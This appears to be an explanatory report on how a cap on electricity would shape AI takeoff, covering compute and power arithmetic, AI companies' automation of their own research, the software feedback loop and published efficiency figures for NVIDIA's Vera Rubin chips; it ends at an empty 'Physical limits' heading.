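# AI Takeoff Under a Power Cap: Fixed Electricity, Automated Researchers and the Software Feedback Loop

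## Background: compute, power and the automation of AI research

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level at research to far beyond it. Writers disagree about whether it would take weeks, years or decades, which would determine how long governments, companies and safety researchers have to respond. AI systems run on specialised chips that draw electricity, and a *power cap* is a limit, in megawatts or gigawatts, on how much power this hardware can draw. A company that hit such a cap could no longer add chips freely. Its researchers could still look for better methods, though, and AI systems now do a growing share of that research. The speed of takeoff would then depend on how much each further unit of research effort improves the methods, and on how much the cap limits the automated researchers and their experiments, which share the same electricity.

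### Compute and electricity

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Running the model means combining its parameters with numbers that represent the input, using multiplications and additions, each of which counts as one operation. *Compute* is the amount of this arithmetic available or used, measured as a rate (operations per second) or as a total (operations used in a training run). Most of it happens on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many operations in parallel.

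Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A given model needs a roughly constant number of operations for each token, so tokens per second is another way to measure a data center's capacity. Better software can produce more tokens from the same number of operations. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI can generate on the order of ten trillion tokens a day.

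Power is the rate at which a device uses electricity, and energy is the total it uses over time. A data centre that draws one gigawatt (a billion watts) uses one gigawatt-hour of energy every hour and 8,760 in a year. Each of the two newest reactors at the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia, US, generates about 1.1 gigawatts, so a one-gigawatt data centre needs nearly all the output of one. A training run that draws 100 megawatts for 100 days uses 240 gigawatt-hours, which one of these reactors produces in about nine days. A power cap limits only the rate, so a company under a cap can still finish a run ten times as large if it waits ten times as long.

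The 100-megawatt example is realistic, if already dated. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, found that the largest training runs had passed 100 megawatts and that their power draw had been growing 2.2-fold a year. Compute for these runs grows faster, at four- to fivefold a year. Power grows more slowly because leading GPUs get about 40% more energy-efficient each year, and because runs have been getting 26% to 50% longer each year, which spreads the work over more days. Dividing the growth in compute by the gains in efficiency and duration leaves a little over twofold a year for power. If that continues, Epoch expects the largest single runs to draw 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030, and thinks more than 100 gigawatts for all AI worldwide is plausible. When it made the forecast, it estimated the capacity of all AI data centres in the United States at 5 gigawatts, and it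 did not model in detail whether anyone can supply so much more.

### What AI companies use compute for

*Training compute* goes into producing a model for release. The developer uses large amounts of text and other data to adjust the model's parameters, in a run that can take three months or more. *Experiment compute* goes into testing research ideas, usually in smaller runs that compare, for example, two mixtures of training data. *Inference compute* goes into running finished models, whether to answer a customer's question or to run an AI agent that writes code or launches experiments for the company's own researchers. An automated researcher therefore uses inference compute to run and experiment compute to test its ideas.

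Epoch AI estimates that AI's power demand splits roughly equally between training, experiments and inference, but says nobody knows how the split will change. This estimate covers power use across AI as a whole, and good public figures for how individual companies divide their spending are scarce. Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending among staff, experiment compute and inference used to do research work, because estimating the returns to research requires those numbers.

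OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) gives a partial view of how one company uses its compute. By mid-August the median researcher there, ranked by use of AI agents, was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and the 90th-percentile user more than $7,000. In August OpenAI also restricted work on Astra, its newest class of models, for security reasons. Over the following week the number of GPUs allocated to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but extra work on other models offset about 85% of the drop. Because chips can move so easily between jobs, a limit on one kind of work probably slows a company much less than a limit on its total power would.

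### Where AI progress has come from

Developers have made AI better by using more compute and by using it better. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, sets out the scheme that most later work follows. (Both are also among the 22 authors of the Chan paper, so the two works do not count as independent support for one another.)

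Developers can get more compute by spending more on chips or by buying better chips for the same money. Eth and Davidson give the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI model that was basically a scaled-up GPT-2. GPT-2 mostly produced incoherent text, while GPT-3 could hold a conversation, translate and write working code.

Software covers everything else: the model's design, the training method, the data, and the scaffolding that lets a finished model use tools or work in several steps. Some software gains let a developer do the same thing with less compute, and others let a model do something new. The two overlap, because a developer who learns to train a model of fixed quality with half the compute can use the rest to train a larger, more capable one. Both count as *algorithmic progress*, which has been quick. Eth and Davidson cite an Epoch estimate that the compute needed to train a language model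 to a given level halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

Research labour is the third source, and it contributes through the other two, since people have to design better chips and find better algorithms. All three grew together over the past decade, which makes their contributions hard to separate. Some of the software gains may have been possible only because the hardware was growing at the same time.

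### The intelligence explosion

The idea that AI could supply its own research labour dates back at least to 1965. In "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. Each machine would design a better one, and human ability would fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues use the term for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

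How fast such a loop could run depends on what the AI improves. If it designs better chips, factories have to make them before anyone benefits. If it expands the supply of chips, people or robots have to build new factories, data centres and power stations. These steps take years. If it improves software, the company can run the better model on the chips it already has almost at once. A *software intelligence explosion* is a self-sustaining acceleration from software improvements alone, with compute and human labour held fixed.

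Eth and Davidson held hardware constant to see whether the software loop could sustain itself, though they did not expect real hardware to stay constant. A binding power cap would bring the real world close to this assumption, apart from any gains from chips that do more computation per watt.

This kind of feedback is not new. Better chips have run better chip-design tools for decades without causing runaway progress. Chan and colleagues reply that AI could differ in how much of the work each generation does on the next. As AI systems take over more research tasks, each software gain speeds up a larger part of the process. Chan and colleagues also list factors that could slow this feedback: diminishing returns as researchers use up the easy ideas, limits on compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and steps such as long training runs that take time whether humans or AI systems manage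 them.

### How much of AI research AI systems now do

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering (writing code, running the infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting results, deciding what to try next). Automation has gone much further in engineering. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged at the company in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

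Claude is very good at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

The evidence on open-ended research is thinner. In one trial, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. By Anthropic's scoring, they closed 97% of the performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. The agents used a combined 800 hours and about $18,000 of compute. But humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models. Anthropic still sees large gaps between Claude and people in choosing what is worth working on.

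The best-known measure of this progress is the length of task that a model can complete. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures task length by the time skilled people need, and a model's score is the length at which it succeeds half the time. Anthropic reports scores of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. Anthropic describes the trend as a doubling roughly every four months, but its three figures work out to a doubling closer to every three months, which matches Chan and colleagues' reading of the data since 2024. Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours, about the most that METR's tasks can measure.

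In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D work overall (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Chan and colleagues define this as AI completing the work autonomously with only high-level human supervision. They report that the share rose from 1% to 26% between March and August.

OpenAI instead compares agents' running time with staff working time. By mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, whereas before June the agents' total running time had been less than the staff's working time. OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People had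 to step in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary and says compute may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks ease.

The companies produced nearly all of these numbers about themselves. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence as almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases. Staff surveys are especially weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report in May and found that the report's survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people are poor at answering such questions accurately.

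The best outside check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November after an 11-week investigation with access to internal data. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained on a composite of benchmark scores 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), a central estimate quoted in the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup, and attributes most of it to AI. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) gives AI's share as about 80%.

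This is the closest thing yet to a measurement of AI speeding up AI, but it is weaker evidence about fixed hardware than it looks. METR ruled out an acceleration in the growth of training compute, but compute could still have grown at its usual pace, in which case the result describes a software speed-up on top of expanding hardware. The 1.9 figure is also far below what staff report. Those who used the most capable internal model put their own productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI. The two numbers cover different periods, and people may well overrate themselves. If something other than labour, such as compute for experiments, were holding research back, that would also produce a gap.

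METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blog post by thezvi that largely accepts METR's findings, notes that the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks, which is the part that matters most for a power cap. The post adds that the acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints, saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

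Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". According to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Anthropic's stock-market filing of 2 November warned that it might soon cross the threshold, and by the 10 November version the company was treating it as reached, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian report relaying the American site Gizmodo.

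On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that models cannot yet build their successors without human intervention but could soon become able to. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic will now wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90. Such a wait lengthens the *generation time*, the time for one pass through the loop from one AI system to the better one it helps to build.

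## What a power cap stops, and why takeoff would then depend on software

Anthropic's 14-day wait limits how soon a new model can work on its successor. A power cap limits how much hardware that model has to work with. Three quantities determine the compute a company gets from its electricity:

*compute = power at the chips × computation per watt × utilisation*

Power at the chips is the part of a site's electricity that reaches the processors. Computation per watt is the number of operations per second a chip can perform for each watt it draws. Utilisation is the fraction of that maximum that the software achieves. It drops when chips wait for data from memory or from one another.

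GPUs get about 40% of the power in AI data centres, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, so a site with a one-gigawatt connection would have 400 megawatts for them. If the chips can do two trillion operations per second per watt and the software achieves half of that (both round numbers for illustration), the site does 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts a recent frontier training run at around 10²⁶ operations, which this site would finish in about three days.

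A cap fixes or nearly fixes the first term. If the limit applies to the grid connection, better cooling can send a larger share of the power to the chips, but a site where 40% already reaches them can gain at most a factor of 2.5. Utilisation in the example could at most double. Computation per watt is the only term that can keep growing for many years, so a capped company gains compute for as long as it can buy newer chips.

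A power cap would still eliminate most of the growth in AI compute. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports an Epoch AI finding that the performance of AI supercomputers had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2019 while their power needs doubled each year. Computation per watt therefore grew only about 1.25-fold a year. At those rates, compute would grow almost 100-fold in five years without a cap, but only about threefold with power fixed.

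Software affects how much the operations achieve, which none of the three terms measures. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes AI research labour as L = C × A, where C is the compute devoted to AI research and A is the efficiency of the AI doing it. If better software doubles A, the same chips do twice as much research. With C nearly fixed, raising A is the main way to get more AI research labour.

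### Other limits on hardware

A company can fail to get more compute for several reasons, and they leave different things free.

| Limit | What the company cannot do | How its compute can still grow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power cap | Draw more electricity | Newer chips, better cooling, higher utilisation |
| Chip shortage | Buy as many chips as it wants | Keeping old chips running beside the few new ones, higher utilisation |
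| Capital shortage | Pay for more chips or sites | Cheaper chips, higher utilisation |
| Complete hardware freeze | Add or replace any hardware | Higher utilisation only |

A power cap and a chip shortage affect old chips differently. During a chip shortage, an old, inefficient GPU is worth running because there is power to spare. Under a power cap, the company would do better to scrap it and use its electricity for a newer one. Eth and Davidson's model assumes a complete freeze, so a power cap is a looser limit than theirs.

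Hardware can be late for reasons other than a lack of power or money. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion on capital projects and finance leases in July to September 2026, against a forecast of $50 billion, according to the Taiwanese report *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (聯合新聞網). Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said outside suppliers had delivered some computing capacity late. She did not blame electricity, and Microsoft kept its full-year plan roughly unchanged.

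### Cases that test the definition

Power caps differ in scope (a site, a company, a country or the world) and in cause. A utility may be unable to deliver more power, or a government may forbid a company from using more.

If a power cap covers only one company, that company's hardware stops growing but its rivals can keep adding more, so AI as a whole could still take off on new hardware. The capped company can also rent capacity from firms that have power. A cap on a single site matters even less, because Google DeepMind has already trained models across several data centre campuses, according to Epoch AI. The cap would have to hold for all the leading developers before takeoff across the industry depended on software.

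In practice power would probably keep growing, but slowly. The record capacity for a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, whereas growth of 10% a year would take more than seven years to double it. Ord holds compute constant on the assumption that it grows much more slowly than the self-reinforcing gains in efficiency, so a cap only has to make compute growth that slow. Compared with software efficiency that doubles about every eight months, hardware is close to fixed if it grows at 10% a year, but not if it doubles every ten months.

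An operator can replace old chips with new ones at the same site without breaching a power cap. If the new GPUs do twice as much computation per watt, the site's compute doubles at the same power draw. The same swap would break a hardware freeze, so the two limits differ more the faster chips improve.

Diverting commercial inference to research gives researchers more compute without changing the total. If a company splits its compute equally among training, experiments and inference, as Epoch AI estimates, moving all its inference compute to experiments would double its experiment compute. The gain may be smaller, because Ostrovsky reports that final training runs took less than a quarter of research compute spending at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. This suggests that experiments already use more than a third of total compute. If they use half, the move would increase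 experiment compute by two-thirds. The company can make this move only once, and it would lose the revenue from its customers.

AI companies can get around a grid limit by generating power on site. Some that could not get connected quickly have put gas turbines beside their data centres, and xAI brought a 140-megawatt site online in 122 days. According to Rabobank's *The sprint* (2026), proposed US projects now include more than 130 gigawatts of on-site capacity, at a higher price than grid power. A power cap therefore has to count electricity from every source, which a limit on grid connections does not do. But generators need fuel and permits too. According to The Week's *Data centers*, New Mexico state regulators blocked a gas pipeline for Project Jupiter, an Oracle data centre, and Oracle issued a legal notice to protect itself against delay or cancellation. A law that limited total power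 would also prevent companies from getting around the cap this way, because it would apply to their own turbines.

### Whether power will bind

There is plenty of evidence that electricity is holding up construction. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes access to electricity as the binding constraint on US computing capacity. Data centres in Northern Virginia, the world's largest market for them, wait up to seven years for power, and developers care far more about getting it soon than about its price. The Week reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies may complete only half of planned data centre capacity in the near term, partly because of local opposition and shortages of turbines and workers. Computertrends' *Datová centra spotřebovávají elektřinu rychleji, než ji USA dokážou vyrábět*, a Czech article on a report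 by the insurance broker Howden, puts annual growth at 19% for data centres' power demand and 2% for grid capacity. Howden expects that the shortage could start to block new data centres around 2030 if they have no other sources of power. Computertrends adds that the chip and memory shortage should ease by early 2028, while the power shortage could last longer.

Several researchers at Epoch AI, however, argue that companies can find the supply if they pay for it. Ostrovsky points out that electricity costs little next to chips, so a developer that can afford the chips can probably afford power from an expensive source. He also cites an estimate that the US grid could free 76 gigawatts if data centres cut their annual consumption by 0.25% by partly shutting down at peak times, though he concedes that they would already be doing so if it were easy. *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*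 (Gillett, 2026) takes a middle position, arguing that the US has the electricity but struggles to get it to data centres. These views conflict less than they seem to, because the optimists mostly discuss supply over several years, while the pessimists mostly discuss how long a given site has to wait. For a takeoff that lasts months, the wait matters more. The 140 megawatts that xAI added in four months came to less than 0.5% of the roughly 30 gigawatts of AI capacity worldwide at the end of 2025. Other companies could build in parallel, and sites already near completion would still open. But nobody could order a large amount of new power after a fast takeoff began and have it in time to matter, even if power were plentiful over a decade.

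### The argument from a power cap to software

The case that takeoff would then depend on software has five premises.

1. A power cap stops the growth of AI hardware.
2. Developers can still improve software on the hardware they have.
3. AI systems can do the research that produces those improvements.
4. The returns to this research are high enough to outrun diminishing returns.
5. No other input holds the research back.

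If premises 1, 2, 3 and 5 are true, whether takeoff is fast depends on premise 4. Economists measure the returns to software research with *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. When AI does all the research and nothing else is in short supply, progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates above 1, with wide uncertainty.

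Premise 1 is too strong, because newer chips do more computation per watt. The argument still holds if compute grows, but much more slowly than software improves. If compute kept growing at its recent pace, takeoff could be fast even if software returns were too low to sustain a feedback loop on their own.

Premise 3 is not yet true, since Claude leads only about a quarter of the work at Anthropic by the company's own count. Until AI can do nearly all of the work, the supply of human researchers will limit the pace of progress, however good the returns are.

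Premise 5 covers data and time, among other things. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. They add that in mathematics and coding, developers now rely more on synthetic data and on models that learn by checking their own attempts. Time can also hold research back. Ord shows that if each pass through the loop takes a fixed time, growth can be very fast but can't become infinite at a finite date, whereas in the simplest models with *r* above 1 it does.

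The main objection to the argument is that if the power cap makes premise 1 true, it also casts doubt on premise 5, because automated researchers and their experiments draw on the same capped supply.

Suppose the site with 400 megawatts at its chips uses half of that power to run AI researchers and half to run their experiments. If a software improvement then halves the compute needed to run each researcher, the company can run twice as many on the same 200 megawatts, so the researchers' own need for power does not stop the loop. But if each experiment needs as much compute as before, each researcher can run only half as many. Moving power to experiments would mean giving up some of the extra researchers. If the company can't judge ideas without tests of a certain size, doubling the researchers may add very little.

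The cap may also weaken premise 4. Researchers estimated *r* from years in which compute grew rapidly, and Chan and colleagues expect *r* to be lower when compute is fixed or grows slowly.

Defenders of the argument can reply that software progress also reduces the compute each experiment needs, that researchers may learn to predict large-scale results from small tests, and that some advances need no experiments at all. Software progress helps in the first way only if experiments don't have to grow with the frontier model. As software improves, the same chips can train a model equivalent to one that once needed far more compute. If a useful experiment has to be a constant fraction of that larger equivalent, the number of operations it takes doesn't fall. Chan and colleagues conclude that in that case the limited data would rule out an explosion through software alone, but that nobody yet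 knows whether experiments have to grow this way.

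## How much more computation each watt can yield

How much a capped company gains from newer chips depends on what one counts. A watt is one joule of energy per second, so a chip that does two trillion operations per second per watt also does two trillion operations per joule. Operations per joule measure the chip. A company that runs AI models cares more about tokens per joule, and the two are related like this:

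*tokens per joule = operations per joule × utilisation ÷ operations per token*

Chip makers mostly control operations per joule. Software strongly affects the other two terms, so tokens per joule can grow tenfold while operations per joule double.

### Why tokens and operations come apart

Number precision affects both measures. A model stores each parameter in a fixed number of bits, and using 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones greatly reduces the energy needed for each multiplication and the amount of data to move. Developers have shifted to shorter formats as they learned to round parameters without losing much quality. Rubin, the newest GPU from the chip maker NVIDIA, can store parameters in just over three bits each by recording each one's position in a table of eight values that 512 parameters share. In *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis,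 Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) calculate that this format would shrink Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, from about 1,490 gigabytes to 1,094. They don't assume the shorter format is as accurate, since its accuracy would depend on how well developers choose the eight values.

Memory is often a tighter limit than arithmetic. To write one token, a GPU has to read the parameters it needs from memory. For the open model GLM-5, that is about 21 gigabytes per token, according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*. A server with eight GPUs from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation can read 64 terabytes a second, so it should be able to write about 3,000 tokens a second for a single user. In SemiAnalysis's tests, conventional software reached at most 256 tokens a second on short prompts and 181 on longer ones, because the delays in launching each small program on the GPU add up. Memory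 bandwidth improves two- to threefold with each GPU generation, but the delay before data arrives hasn't improved.

The usual remedy is batching, in which the GPU reads the parameters once and uses them for many requests. This produces more tokens in total but makes each user wait longer. In one configuration that SemiAnalysis measured, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each GPU's output from about 5,900 tokens a second to 200.

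A company that runs AI researchers under a power cap could get up to 30 times as many tokens from the same GPUs by running each researcher at a tenth of the speed. It might choose not to, because slower researchers could lengthen the generation time. Speed also affects how many researchers a gigawatt can run, so any figure for tokens per joule should come with a response speed.

### The long-run trend

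Epoch AI estimates that the number of operations per joule grows 40% a year for leading AI GPUs and 26% a year for a broader set of GPUs used in machine learning. At these rates, efficiency doubles about every two years for the leading chips and every three years for the broader set. Over a decade, it would increase by a factor of 29 for the leading chips and 10 for the broader set. Epoch considers both rates broadly consistent with Koomey's law, the observation that the energy efficiency of computing has grown exponentially for decades.

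For a company under a power cap, 40% is the better guide, because the company would have a strong reason to buy the most efficient chips. That figure may still be optimistic for the long run. Epoch expects some future gains to come from using shorter number formats in training, but this source will run out. Going from 16 bits to 4 takes two halvings, and only two more are possible before the format reaches a single bit.

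### What tests of Vera Rubin have found

NVIDIA sells Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin, as racks of 72 GPUs that work as one machine. The Blackwell racks come in two versions, the GB200 and the improved GB300. By July 2026, Vera Rubin racks were running at several cloud companies. NVIDIA and others have published very different figures for how much more computation these racks get from each watt than Blackwell racks do.

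The largest figure is NVIDIA's own measurement. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026), published on 24 August, reports that Vera Rubin delivers up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of the GB300. NVIDIA used AgentX, a benchmark that SemiAnalysis launched the same day (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026, *AgentX*). AgentX replays recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, including the pauses while the agent uses its tools. The test ran DeepSeek V4-Pro at 160 tokens a second per user. NVIDIA described the result as pending review by SemiAnalysis, and its technical post still said so in early November.

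SemiAnalysis has since published AgentX results for Vera Rubin, but press coverage doesn't settle whether those results confirm the 30-fold figure. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Rises Premarket* reports that SemiAnalysis expects a gigawatt of Vera Rubin to earn 39% more revenue and 42% more profit than the strongest GB300 setup, though the article's headline gives twice the profit. It also reports a gain of up to 67-fold in throughput per dollar at 170 tokens a second. These numbers are probably compatible, because a GB300 may be close to its fastest sustainable speed at 170 tokens a second, where almost any newer machine would have a large advantage. The gap is much smaller if each machine runs at its most profitable speed. Revenue isn't a measure of efficiency, since faster tokens sell for more, but a 39% gain is hard to reconcile with a gigawatt now doing 30 times as much work in general.

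The figures from MLPerf Endpoints, a benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, are easier to check because NVIDIA (2026) published the raw numbers. The test ran Kimi K3 on coding and office tasks, with at least 50 tokens a second for each user. A Vera Rubin system with 32 GPUs produced 41,414 tokens a second on 100.9 kilowatts, or 0.41 tokens per joule. A GB300 system with 48 GPUs produced 2,210 tokens a second on 60 kilowatts, or 0.037 tokens per joule. The Vera Rubin system therefore produced about 11 times as many tokens per joule. MLCommons has verified the GB300 result, but the Vera Rubin result is provisional.

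Batching accounts for much of that gap. The Vera Rubin system served 1,024 requests at once, or 32 per GPU, while the GB300 system served 48, or one per GPU. The difference is larger for agents than for chatbots, because agents' conversations keep growing. In the MLPerf data, the median context (the text a model must take into account) grew from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th. A GPU with more and faster memory can hold more of these long histories, and so fit more requests into each batch.

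CoreWeave, a cloud company, reported in July that Vera Rubin produced ten times as many tokens per megawatt as Blackwell. Its test used DeepSeek R1, an older model, and much shorter requests. Ibarra and colleagues reexamined the claim using their own Blackwell measurements and CoreWeave's Vera Rubin data, which they had not verified. They found the tenfold gain only against a GB200 running software from 2025. Against a GB300 with July 2026 software, the advantage was about twofold at speeds up to 100 tokens a second per user and rose to about fourfold near 200. After a dip, it reached 5.4-fold at 300, but only because the GB300 could barely run at that speed.

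| Test | Who measured Vera Rubin | Blackwell baseline | Gain in tokens per watt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentX, DeepSeek V4-Pro, 160 tokens/s per user | NVIDIA | GB300 | up to 30× |
| MLPerf Endpoints, Kimi K3, 50 tokens/s per user | NVIDIA (provisional) | GB300 | about 11× |
| DeepSeek R1, about 150 tokens/s per user | CoreWeave | GB200, 2025 software | about 10× |
| DeepSeek R1, about 200 tokens/s per user | CoreWeave | GB300, July 2026 software | about 4× |
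| DeepSeek R1, up to 100 tokens/s per user | CoreWeave | GB300, July 2026 software | about 2× |

The gains from the previous generation, Hopper, to Blackwell varied even more. NVIDIA reports that the GB300 delivers up to 15 times the throughput per megawatt of a Hopper server on DeepSeek V4-Pro and up to 80 times on the larger Kimi K3. Both comparisons use the same benchmark and the same two machines.

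### Separating the chip from the software

Software alone can produce gains as large as these. SemiAnalysis ran DeepSeek R1 on one type of Blackwell GPU and got about 1,000 tokens a second from each GPU with basic software. It got about 8,000 after spreading the model across many GPUs and using separate groups of GPUs to read prompts and to write answers, and about 14,000 when the model also predicted several tokens at a time. NVIDIA's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* claims that software improved performance per watt for DeepSeek V4 by up to five times in one month.

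Better serving software raises *inference efficiency*, or useful output per unit of compute, which takeoff forecasters already count as algorithmic progress. If someone takes the tenfold CoreWeave figure as growth in computation per watt and then adds a separate allowance for better software, they count part of the gain twice.

Avoiding this means running the same model at the same response speed on both chips, with software from the same date, and crediting only the resulting ratio to the hardware. At 150 tokens a second, this reduces CoreWeave's tenfold gain to roughly threefold, judging by the twofold and fourfold results at speeds on either side. The remaining factor of about three came from a year of work on Blackwell's software, plus the smaller step from the GB200 to the GB300.

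The split between hardware and software gains is rough. Vera Rubin's software is still young, so comparing it with a mature Blackwell probably understates the new chip, and Ibarra and colleagues expect Vera Rubin's lead to grow. Some gains also require changes to both hardware and software. Hopper GPUs have no native support for 4-bit arithmetic, and SemiAnalysis found that the GB300's lead over a Hopper GPU rose from about 17-fold at 8 bits to 32-fold when the GB300 used 4 bits. NVIDIA built the 4-bit circuits, but developers also had to learn how to round a model to 4 bits without badly degrading it. A forecaster can count this gain as either hardware or software, as long as it is counted only once.

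Performance per watt has improved less for training than for inference. ServerNews' *Платформа NVIDIA Vera Rubin обошла конкурентов во всех тестах MLPerf Training v6.1* reports that Vera Rubin was up to twice as fast per GPU as the GB300 in training benchmarks. But in NVIDIA's Kimi K3 test, the Vera Rubin system drew 3.2 kilowatts per GPU and the GB300 system 1.25. The ratio may be different in training, since the GB300 was serving so few requests in that test, but the gain per watt in training is probably well short of two. If so, new chips would help a power-capped company run more automated researchers, but would help much less with the researchers' experiments, most of which involve training.

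Reinforcement learning falls somewhere between, because models must generate a lot of text to learn from. In the first commercial use of Vera Rubin, by the coding-agent company Cognition, reinforcement learning throughput per GPU was 3.8 times that of the GB200, according to the Russian report *Покупать физический сервер необязательно* (2026).

Vera Rubin doubles tokens per watt at moderate speeds on like-for-like software. That is a gain of 41% a year if chip generations come two years apart, which is close to Epoch's trend. If they come every year, chips are currently improving faster than the trend.

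### A one-gigawatt fleet

A company benefits from a better chip only once it has installed it. Suppose a company's AI hardware is all the same age and draws one gigawatt, the most a cap allows. Each year's new chips do 40% more computation per watt than the previous year's. Every year the company replaces the oldest fifth of its hardware, 200 megawatts, with new chips that draw the same amount of power.

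In the first year, four-fifths of the power still goes to old chips and one-fifth goes to chips that do 1.4 times as much computation per watt. Total compute rises to only 0.8 + 0.2 × 1.4 = 1.08 times the original. In the second year, the company installs chips that do 1.4² = 1.96 times as much computation per watt as the old ones, and total compute rises to 0.6 + 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.2 × 1.96 = 1.27 times the original.

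| Year | Power still going to original chips | Fleet compute (start = 1) | Growth over the year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80% | 1.08 | 8% |
| 2 | 60% | 1.27 | 18% |
| 3 | 40% | 1.62 | 27% |
| 4 | 20% | 2.19 | 35% |
| 5 | 0% | 3.06 | 40% |

By the fifth year the original chips are gone. From then on, each fifth of the fleet is 40% more efficient than the corresponding fifth was a year earlier, so the fleet's total computation grows 40% a year. The fleet never catches up with the newest hardware. In year 5 the latest chips are 5.4 times as efficient as the originals, while the fleet does only 3.06 times as much computation as it did at the start.

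A company that already replaced a fifth of a fixed fleet every year would have chips of all ages, and its computation would grow at 40% from the start. AI companies are probably closer to the slow start in the table, because they have expanded so quickly that most of their chips are recent.

The company could also replace its whole fleet every year. Compute would then grow 40% a year from year 1, but the company would have to buy five times as much hardware. Even one-fifth of the fleet is a large purchase, because 200 megawatts would run about 63,000 Rubin GPUs at 3.2 kilowatts each. Ibarra and colleagues estimate the full cost of owning and running one at $3.57 an hour, or about $2 billion a year for 63,000.

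Inference could grow much faster than this. If the company replaced the first fifth of its fleet with Vera Rubin chips that produced twice as many tokens per watt as the old ones, total tokens would rise by 20%. With the elevenfold gain from the Kimi K3 test, the fleet would produce about three times as many tokens as before (0.8 + 0.2 × 11), but only on large models at response speeds that suit the new chip.

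Wasting less power would add to these gains. NVIDIA claims that its power-management software lets operators run up to 40% more GPUs on the same supply. If so, a company could make a one-time gain about as large as a year of chip progress gives the newest hardware.

### Physical limits

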